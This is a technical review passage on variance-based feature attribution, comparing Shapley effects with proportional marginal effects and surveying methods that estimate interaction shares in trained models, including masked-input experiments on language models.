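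Herin and colleagues observe this pattern in the Ishigami function with independent inputs, where X₃ acts only through its interaction with X₁ and PME give it more than Shapley effects do. Herin and colleagues suggest this happens because X₁'s overall effect isn't overwhelmingly larger, but the two-input formula implies that a larger gap between the total effects would give X₃ an even larger part of the interaction. For the model X₁ + X₁X₂, PME give X₁ two thirds of the variance and X₂ one third at every correlation except ±1. The Shapley shares are 0.75 and 0.25 for independent inputs, and both approach one half as the correlation approaches ±1. Herin and colleagues regard the stability of PME as an advantage for understanding the model, although PME still give X₂ two thirds of the interaction when the inputs are independent.

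Herin and colleagues also compare the two rules on a model of a robot arm with four segments, using 2,000 simulated positions. The segments' angles are strongly correlated, and each segment is shorter than the previous one. The length of the first segment gets 35 percent of the variance under Shapley effects and 48 percent under PME. The second angle's share rises from 10 to 15 percent, while the shares of the other three angles fall. They value PME for this clearer ranking, but the test has no correct division to compare the results with, so it can't show whether the ranking is also more accurate.

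### Whether a proxy deserves credit

The strongest objection to PME is that an input the model does not use can still be informative about the output. Herin and colleagues accept that crediting correlated inputs can be valuable for deciding which inputs to prioritise, and they recommend using Shapley effects alongside PME. An input with a positive Shapley effect and a PME of zero is related to the output only through other inputs.

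*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes marginal importance, what an input explains alone, from conditional importance, what it adds when all the others are known. In Cho and Joseph's example, X₃ explains 41 percent of the variance alone but adds only about 0.00001 percent when the other two inputs are known. Suppose X₁ is an expensive scan and X₃ a cheap blood test. The 41 percent matters to a clinic without a scanner, but a clinic that already scans every patient has no use for the blood test. The Shapley share of 20 percent averages the two cases and describes neither clinic. PME are nearly right for the second clinic but would mislead the first.

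In an audit of a lending model, PME, like marginal removal, give race no credit if the model uses only a close substitute such as postcodes. To see that the model's decisions differ between racial groups, a regulator would need the output variance that race explains on its own.

An analyst who only wants to find unused inputs may not need PME, since PME derive their zeros from the total effects of inputs and groups of inputs. PME also divide the variance among the remaining inputs, but when inputs interact, this division is less convincing than the zeros because of how PME treat the interaction in (2X₁ + X₂)².

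Unused inputs are hard to identify in real data because estimated total effects are rarely exactly zero, and noise in the outcome can raise them further. Cho and Joseph's method, PRIME (proportional inclusive marginal effects), therefore selects the inputs that improve prediction and calculates PME only for those. Cho and Joseph prove that keeping some unnecessary inputs by mistake doesn't change the true PME, assuming that there is only one smallest set of inputs that predicts as well as all of them together.

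Duplicates violate this assumption, and near-duplicates come close. Suppose again that the output is X₁ and the model ignores X₂. If the two inputs have a correlation of 0.999, their Shapley shares are 0.501 and 0.499, while their PME are 1 and 0. The difference in PME depends entirely on the 0.2 percent of the variance that X₂ can't explain. If the output were X₂, the data would look almost the same, but the PME would be 0 and 1. With a perfect correlation, the PME jump to one half each. Someone who can inspect the model's code can check which input it uses, but someone with only a few hundred noisy observations usually can't tell, and may get a confident ranking that a new sample would reverse.

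## Measuring the split in trained models

So far, nearly every variance component has come from a formula. Such formulas are rarely available for trained models, so analysts estimate explained variance by running the model many times. Shapley effects are hard to estimate this way because they depend on the explained variance of all 2^d subsets of the d inputs. With 20 inputs there are about a million subsets, and each needs many runs.

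Computing the interaction share alone takes much less computation. If the inputs are independent, it is 1 minus the sum of the first-order indices, which requires only d explained variances and the output variance. If the inputs are correlated, one fit of the best additive predictor is enough. Dividing the interactions among the inputs requires computation that grows exponentially with d, and most estimation methods try to reduce it.

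### Sampling orders of inputs

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of the inputs, so it can be estimated from a random sample of orders. *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (Hirono and Goda, 2026) starts from an existing method for independent inputs. The method takes two independent draws of all the inputs, x and y, and a random order. It replaces the entries of x with those of y one at a time in that order, running the model after each replacement. As with total effects, half the squared difference between the new output and the original one estimates the variance lost when the replaced inputs are unknown. Each input is assigned the amount by which its replacement raises this estimate.

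For (X₁ + X₂)², suppose x = (1, 2), y = (0, −1) and X₁ is replaced first. The outputs are 9, then 4, then 1. Half the squared change from the first output is 5²/2 = 12.5 after one replacement and 8²/2 = 32 after both, so X₁ gets 12.5 and X₂ gets the remaining 19.5. The true Shapley effects are both 4, so the estimate from a single order is very noisy. Reducing the standard error of the estimated output variance to 5 percent takes 3,200 orders, or 9,600 runs. The square of a weighted sum of d Gaussian inputs needs the same number of orders, but each order takes d + 1 runs.

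With correlated inputs, combining entries from two independent draws produces input vectors with the wrong joint distribution. One must instead redraw the unknown inputs given the known ones, which can be difficult even if complete input vectors are easy to draw. In Hirono and Goda's flood model, the simulation first draws two uncertain parameters of the flood distribution and then draws two floods. Holding a flood fixed and redrawing the parameters reverses this order, because the parameters must be drawn given the flood. A Markov chain can do this by repeatedly updating the unknown inputs at random until their distribution is close to the right one, but stopping after finitely many steps leaves a bias.

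Hirono and Goda remove the bias with a second chain that uses the same random numbers and runs one step behind. The estimator adds the differences between the two chains' results until the chains meet. On average, each difference equals the change in the first chain's expected result over one step, so the sum supplies exactly what the early stop left out. The chains stay together after they meet, so the computation can end there. Neighbouring subsets in an order also share random numbers, so subtracting their estimates cancels part of the noise. In four tests on the flood model and a model of a two-phase material, this sharing reduced the total variance of the estimated contributions by about 60 to 78 percent.

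The method assumes that complete input vectors can be drawn exactly and that the chains meet quickly enough. In a test with eight correlated inputs, each +1 or −1, the exact output variance is 3.371. Uncorrected chains give 3.278 on average, an error that repeating them does not remove, while the corrected chains gave 3.370. In one version of the flood model, the two distribution parameters each received about 0.9 percent of the variance, with standard errors of about 0.3 percentage points, although neither appears in the formula for the water level. Their uncorrected estimates were negative.

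The correction also adds noise, and in that version of the flood model, uncorrected chains were more accurate overall for the same number of runs. In the eight-input test, a simpler estimator was more efficient because exact conditional draws were available. All the tests have eight or nine inputs, and none uses a trained network.

### Using the structure of the model

If the form of the model is known, far fewer runs may be enough. A polynomial chaos expansion of (X₁ + X₂)² up to degree 2 has six terms, including the constant, so six well-chosen runs determine all the coefficients, which give the exact variance components.

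But the number of terms grows quickly. A full expansion to degree 2 has 66 terms for ten inputs and 5,151 for a hundred. At degree 3, a hundred inputs give 176,851 terms. A regression needs at least as many model runs as terms, unless the analyst assumes that most coefficients are zero. The inputs must also be independent, with known distributions. The omitted terms must be small, which is a poor assumption for functions with jumps.

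Some models are built from functional ANOVA terms. A Gaussian process predicts the output at a new point from a weighted sum of that point's similarities to the training points. In a functional ANOVA Gaussian process, each similarity is a sum with one term per subset of inputs, and each term is a product of one-input similarity functions, each adjusted to average to zero. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure to compute Shapley effects without enumerating every subset.

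For each input j, let L_j be a matrix with one entry for each pair of training points. The entry is the average, over the distribution of X_j, of the product of its similarities to the two points. Let α be the vector of weights that the model gives to the training points, and let c_q be the scale it gives to all terms with q inputs. The variance component of a subset T is then

σ²_T = c_|T|² αᵀL_Tα,

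where L_T is the entry-by-entry product of the matrices L_j for the inputs in T. Dividing each component equally gives φ_i = αᵀM_iα, with

M_i = L_i × [c₁²e₀ + (c₂²/2)e₁ + (c₃²/3)e₂ + … + (c_d²/d)e_{d−1}].

Here all products of matrices are again entry by entry, and e_r is the sum of the products of every r different matrices other than L_i. Newton's identities give these sums without listing the products. If p_s is the sum of the s-th powers of the matrices, then e₀ = 1 and

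e_r = (e_{r−1}p₁ − e_{r−2}p₂ + e_{r−3}p₃ − … ± e₀p_r)/r.

For example, suppose three other inputs have the entries 2, 3 and 4 in the same position. Then p₁ = 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 and p₂ = 4 + 9 + 16 = 29, so e₂ = (9 × 9 − 29)/2 = 26, which equals 2 × 3 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 4. For each input, about d² such steps replace a sum over 2^(d−1) subsets.

The same recursion can compute how the variance splits between single inputs and interactions. If it includes all d matrices, c_r²αᵀe_rα is the combined variance of all terms with exactly r inputs, so one pass gives the shares due to main effects, pairs, triples and so on.

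The results are exact for the fitted model's mean prediction if the inputs are independent. They can still be wrong about the process that generated the data if the model fits it badly. Mohammadi and colleagues timed a closely related algorithm that explains single predictions. With 22 inputs, it took 0.62 seconds, compared with over 2,600 seconds for direct enumeration, and with 100 inputs it took a few seconds. The variance version processes a matrix entry for every pair of training points, so the computation it requires also grows with the square of their number.

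For inputs with finitely many categories, Ferrere and colleagues give an exact decomposition that allows any dependence between the inputs. They build the term for a subset A from functions that each start as a product of one factor per input in A. The factor is +1 if the input is in a chosen category, −1 if it is in the last category and 0 otherwise. They then divide the product by the probability of the observed combination of inputs in A. Averaging multiplies by the same probability, which cancels the division, and the +1 and −1 then sum to zero. This makes each function uncorrelated with every function of fewer inputs from A.

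The coefficients come from a system of linear equations with one equation for each possible combination of categories. This is practical for up to about 10,000 combinations. The full calculation took 0.5 seconds for a data set with 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds for one with 12,960.

Most real data sets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible input combinations, so the decomposition is not unique. If two inputs are always equal, their effect can be assigned to either one. Ferrere and colleagues choose the simplest description by adding functions of single inputs first and skipping any function that the earlier ones already reproduce. The total variance that main effects explain doesn't depend on this choice, because it equals the variance explained by the best additive predictor.

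Boosted trees need another approach. *Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees* (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) presents one called Q-SHAP, which divides the model's R² among its inputs. When an input is missing, Q-SHAP follows both branches of any split on that input and weights them by the share of training data in each. In the paper's example, an observation reaches a leaf with the prediction 20 when both inputs are known. When the second input is missing, the prediction becomes 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 25.

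R² depends on squared predictions, and the square of a sum over leaves is a sum over pairs of leaves. For each pair, only the inputs on the paths to its two leaves matter. The running time for one observation and one tree with L leaves and depth D is therefore proportional to L²D², regardless of the total number of inputs. When inputs are correlated, the branch weights only approximate conditional means.

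Jiang and colleagues compared Q-SHAP with SAGE and SPVIM in simulations where the true values were known. With 1,000 observations, 100 inputs and strong noise, Q-SHAP overestimated the total R² by 0.02 to 0.03 on average, SAGE underestimated it by 0.05 to 0.06, and SPVIM overestimated it by 0.24 to 0.26. On stock returns with 100 inputs, Q-SHAP took 41 seconds, SAGE 26 hours and SPVIM 138 hours. The simulations are a weak test of how well Q-SHAP handles interactions, because two of the three simulated models contain interactions and these account for only 2 to 3 percent of the variance that the inputs explain.

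### Main-effect shares in models of categorical data

Ferrere and colleagues measure the split most directly, reporting how much of a trained model's output the main effects alone reproduce. They use the data set itself, with its correlations, as the reference distribution, so the R² of the main effects is their share of the output variance, and the rest is pure interaction.

| Data | Model | Number of inputs | Distinct rows | R² of main effects |
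|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Classifier | 22 | 8,124 | about 1 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 784 | 60,000 | 0.54 |
| Connect-4 positions | Random forest | 42 | 67,000 | 0.45 |
| Dota 2 matches | Neural network | 113 | 102,000 | 0.36 |
| Poker hands | Transformer | 10 | 25,000 | 0.003 |

The share ranges from almost none to almost all of the variance, so there is no typical value to assume for a new model. Poker is close to the product X₁X₂, because a single card gives almost no information about whether the hand contains a pair. Even the 0.003 is what we would expect by chance from fitting 75 coefficients to 25,000 unrelated values.

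The mushroom result doesn't show that the classifier is additive. The classifier predicts the probability of one class from 22 inputs, which allow about 10¹⁴ combinations. The data contain only 8,124 of these. An additive function that matches the classifier on those combinations could differ from it on others, just as an additive function can nearly match (X₁ + X₂)² when the inputs are strongly correlated.

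For the digits, the inputs are black-or-white pixels and the output is the predicted probability that the image shows a 3. Adding interactions between nearby pixels raised R² from 0.54 to 0.77 with 2,500 functions in total and to 0.86 with 10,000. Some of this gain could come from overfitting. If the part of the output that main effects miss were noise, 10,000 functions would still raise R² by about 0.07.

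### Language models with masked inputs

Studies of language models usually measure how the output varies when random parts of one fixed text are hidden, rather than how it varies across different texts. Each input is a switch that keeps or hides one word, and the variance is over random settings of the switches.

For the squared sum, (x₁ + x₂)², the interaction share depends on which values of x₁ and x₂ are switched on and off. Suppose each input is set to zero when its switch is off, and each switch is independently on half of the time. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 0 with both switches off, 1 with one on and 4 with both on. The output variance is 2.25, of which interaction makes up 0.25, or 11 percent. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the output is 1 if exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise, so interaction makes up all of the variance. When the inputs are instead drawn from independent Gaussians,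 the interaction share is 50 percent.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) mask a model's inputs with random switches, each on half of the time. They run the model on the masked inputs, train boosted trees to predict its output from the switches, and then rewrite the trees as a weighted sum of products of ±1 variables. Because the switches are independent and equally likely to be on or off, the squared coefficients of these products are variance components. In two tasks, about 200 coefficients reproduced nearly everything the trees had learned.

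| Task | What the switches control | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | Score for a positive review |
| HotpotQA questions | 64–128 sentences | How improbable the original answer becomes |
| DROP questions | 256–512 words | How improbable the original answer becomes |
| Captioned images | 60–85 image patches and words | Loss in matching images to captions |
| History questions | 96 attention heads | Share of 120 questions answered correctly |

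The first four rows report how well the method predicts the output for new masks. For comparison, Butler and colleagues fit a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero. Every additive function of on-off switches is linear, so with enough masks the R² of this regression approaches the main-effect share. The regression's R² levelled off as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving and fitted the outputs about 15 to 25 percent better. This is good evidence that interactions matter in these models. But the paper gives numbers only for the improvement and shows the R² values in charts, so it doesn't state the main-effect share.

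ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX, an earlier method by the same group, but it still uses up to 16,384 runs for a text of 256 words. The reduction depends on large interactions having subsets with large effects, a pattern that trees find easily. Butler and colleagues checked for this pattern in 20 examples each from the film reviews and captioned images. More than 80 percent of the subsets formed by removing one feature from a large interaction also had effects among the largest. In simulations without this pattern, the trees did worse.

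The last row of the table covers parts of the model, called attention heads, instead of parts of the text. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 in each of its 32 layers. Butler and colleagues switched off random sets of heads in three layers at a time, at the beginning, middle or end of the network, and measured accuracy on history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each experiment used 5,000 random sets and took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

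Butler and colleagues divided the variance over these random sets of heads into linear effects, interactions within a layer and interactions between layers. Interactions, especially those within a layer, accounted for a markedly larger share of the variance in the deeper layers. This is a direct measurement of the split, but again the shares appear only in a chart. Part of the interaction may come from the experiment itself. To compensate for missing heads, they scale up the outputs of the remaining heads in the same layer, so the effect of removing one head depends on how many others remain. But the scaling rule is the same in every layer, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase with depth.

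They also used the fitted functions to choose which heads to keep. The heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy on new questions than those chosen by linear regression or the best of 5,000 random selections. This shows that interactions help in pruning a model, but not that they account for a large share of the variance. For example, if ten heads help only when all ten are present, they help in only 1 of 1,024 random sets and account for little variance, but removing any one of them would still lose the entire benefit.

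### Adding interaction terms to Shapley estimates

Interactions can also matter to an analyst who wants only one score per input. KernelSHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, evaluates a sample of input subsets and fits their values with a linear function of which inputs are present. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds product terms for pairs or larger groups of inputs to this regression, then divides each fitted interaction equally among its members. The estimates approach the exact Shapley values as the sample grows to include all subsets, whichever interactions the analyst adds.

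In the benchmarks, adding interaction terms made the estimated Shapley values more accurate. It also made the regression larger, so 100 inputs and all their pairs require more than 5,050 evaluated subsets.

For pairs, one can get the same benefit without fitting any interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that if KernelSHAP always samples a subset together with its complement, its estimates are exactly those of PolySHAP with all pairs. The square of a weighted sum shows why this helps. If the inputs in S have combined weight share r, then S explains a share r² of the variance and its complement explains (1 − r)². The difference is

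r² − (1 − r)² = 2r − 1,

which is linear in the weight shares, so the interaction has dropped out.

These results measure errors in Shapley estimates, not the amount of interaction in a model. For the squared sum, the paired method gives the exact Shapley shares even when interactions account for 99 percent of the variance. Pair interactions could therefore be large even if adding pairs to a method that already uses complements improves the estimates only slightly.

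### Additive models against black boxes

Another way to look for interactions is to train an additive model on the same data and measure how much worse it predicts. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) propose this as a test of whether SHAP values can adequately describe a black-box model. They also develop a way to train additive models on masked inputs so that the SHAP values can be read directly from them.

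| Data and measure | Black box | Additive model | Model with some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals, normalised squared error | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree cover, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Birds, 200 species, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Birds, 37 families, accuracy | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

The bike data allow a rough estimate of the split. The 13 inputs include the hour, the type of day and the weather, and the reference distribution is the data set. If the errors are shares of the variance in demand, the model with interactions explains about 93.8 percent of that variance and the additive model 82.6 percent. Interactions therefore account for about 12 percent of the variance that the inputs can explain. Much of this comes from the interaction between the hour and the working day, since people ride at different times on weekends. The estimate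 assumes that both models are close to the best of their kind. It applies to demand itself, not to the output of the black-box network.

The other rows report accuracy, which can't be converted to a share of variance because it depends only on which class gets the highest score. For the bird images, the inputs are image patches, and the last column allows interactions within three-by-three blocks of patches. The remaining gap suggests that the network uses larger or more distant combinations of patches, although Enouen and Liu acknowledge that a better additive architecture might close part of it.

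They conclude that one can generally trust SHAP values if an additive model matches the black box. Their theorems show that this isn't always enough when inputs are correlated. For example, an additive model matches X₁ + X₂ perfectly. But if the inputs are standard Gaussians with correlation 0.5, the SHAP value of X₁, computed with true conditional means, is 1.25x₁ − 0.25x₂, which depends on x₂ even though the model has no interaction.
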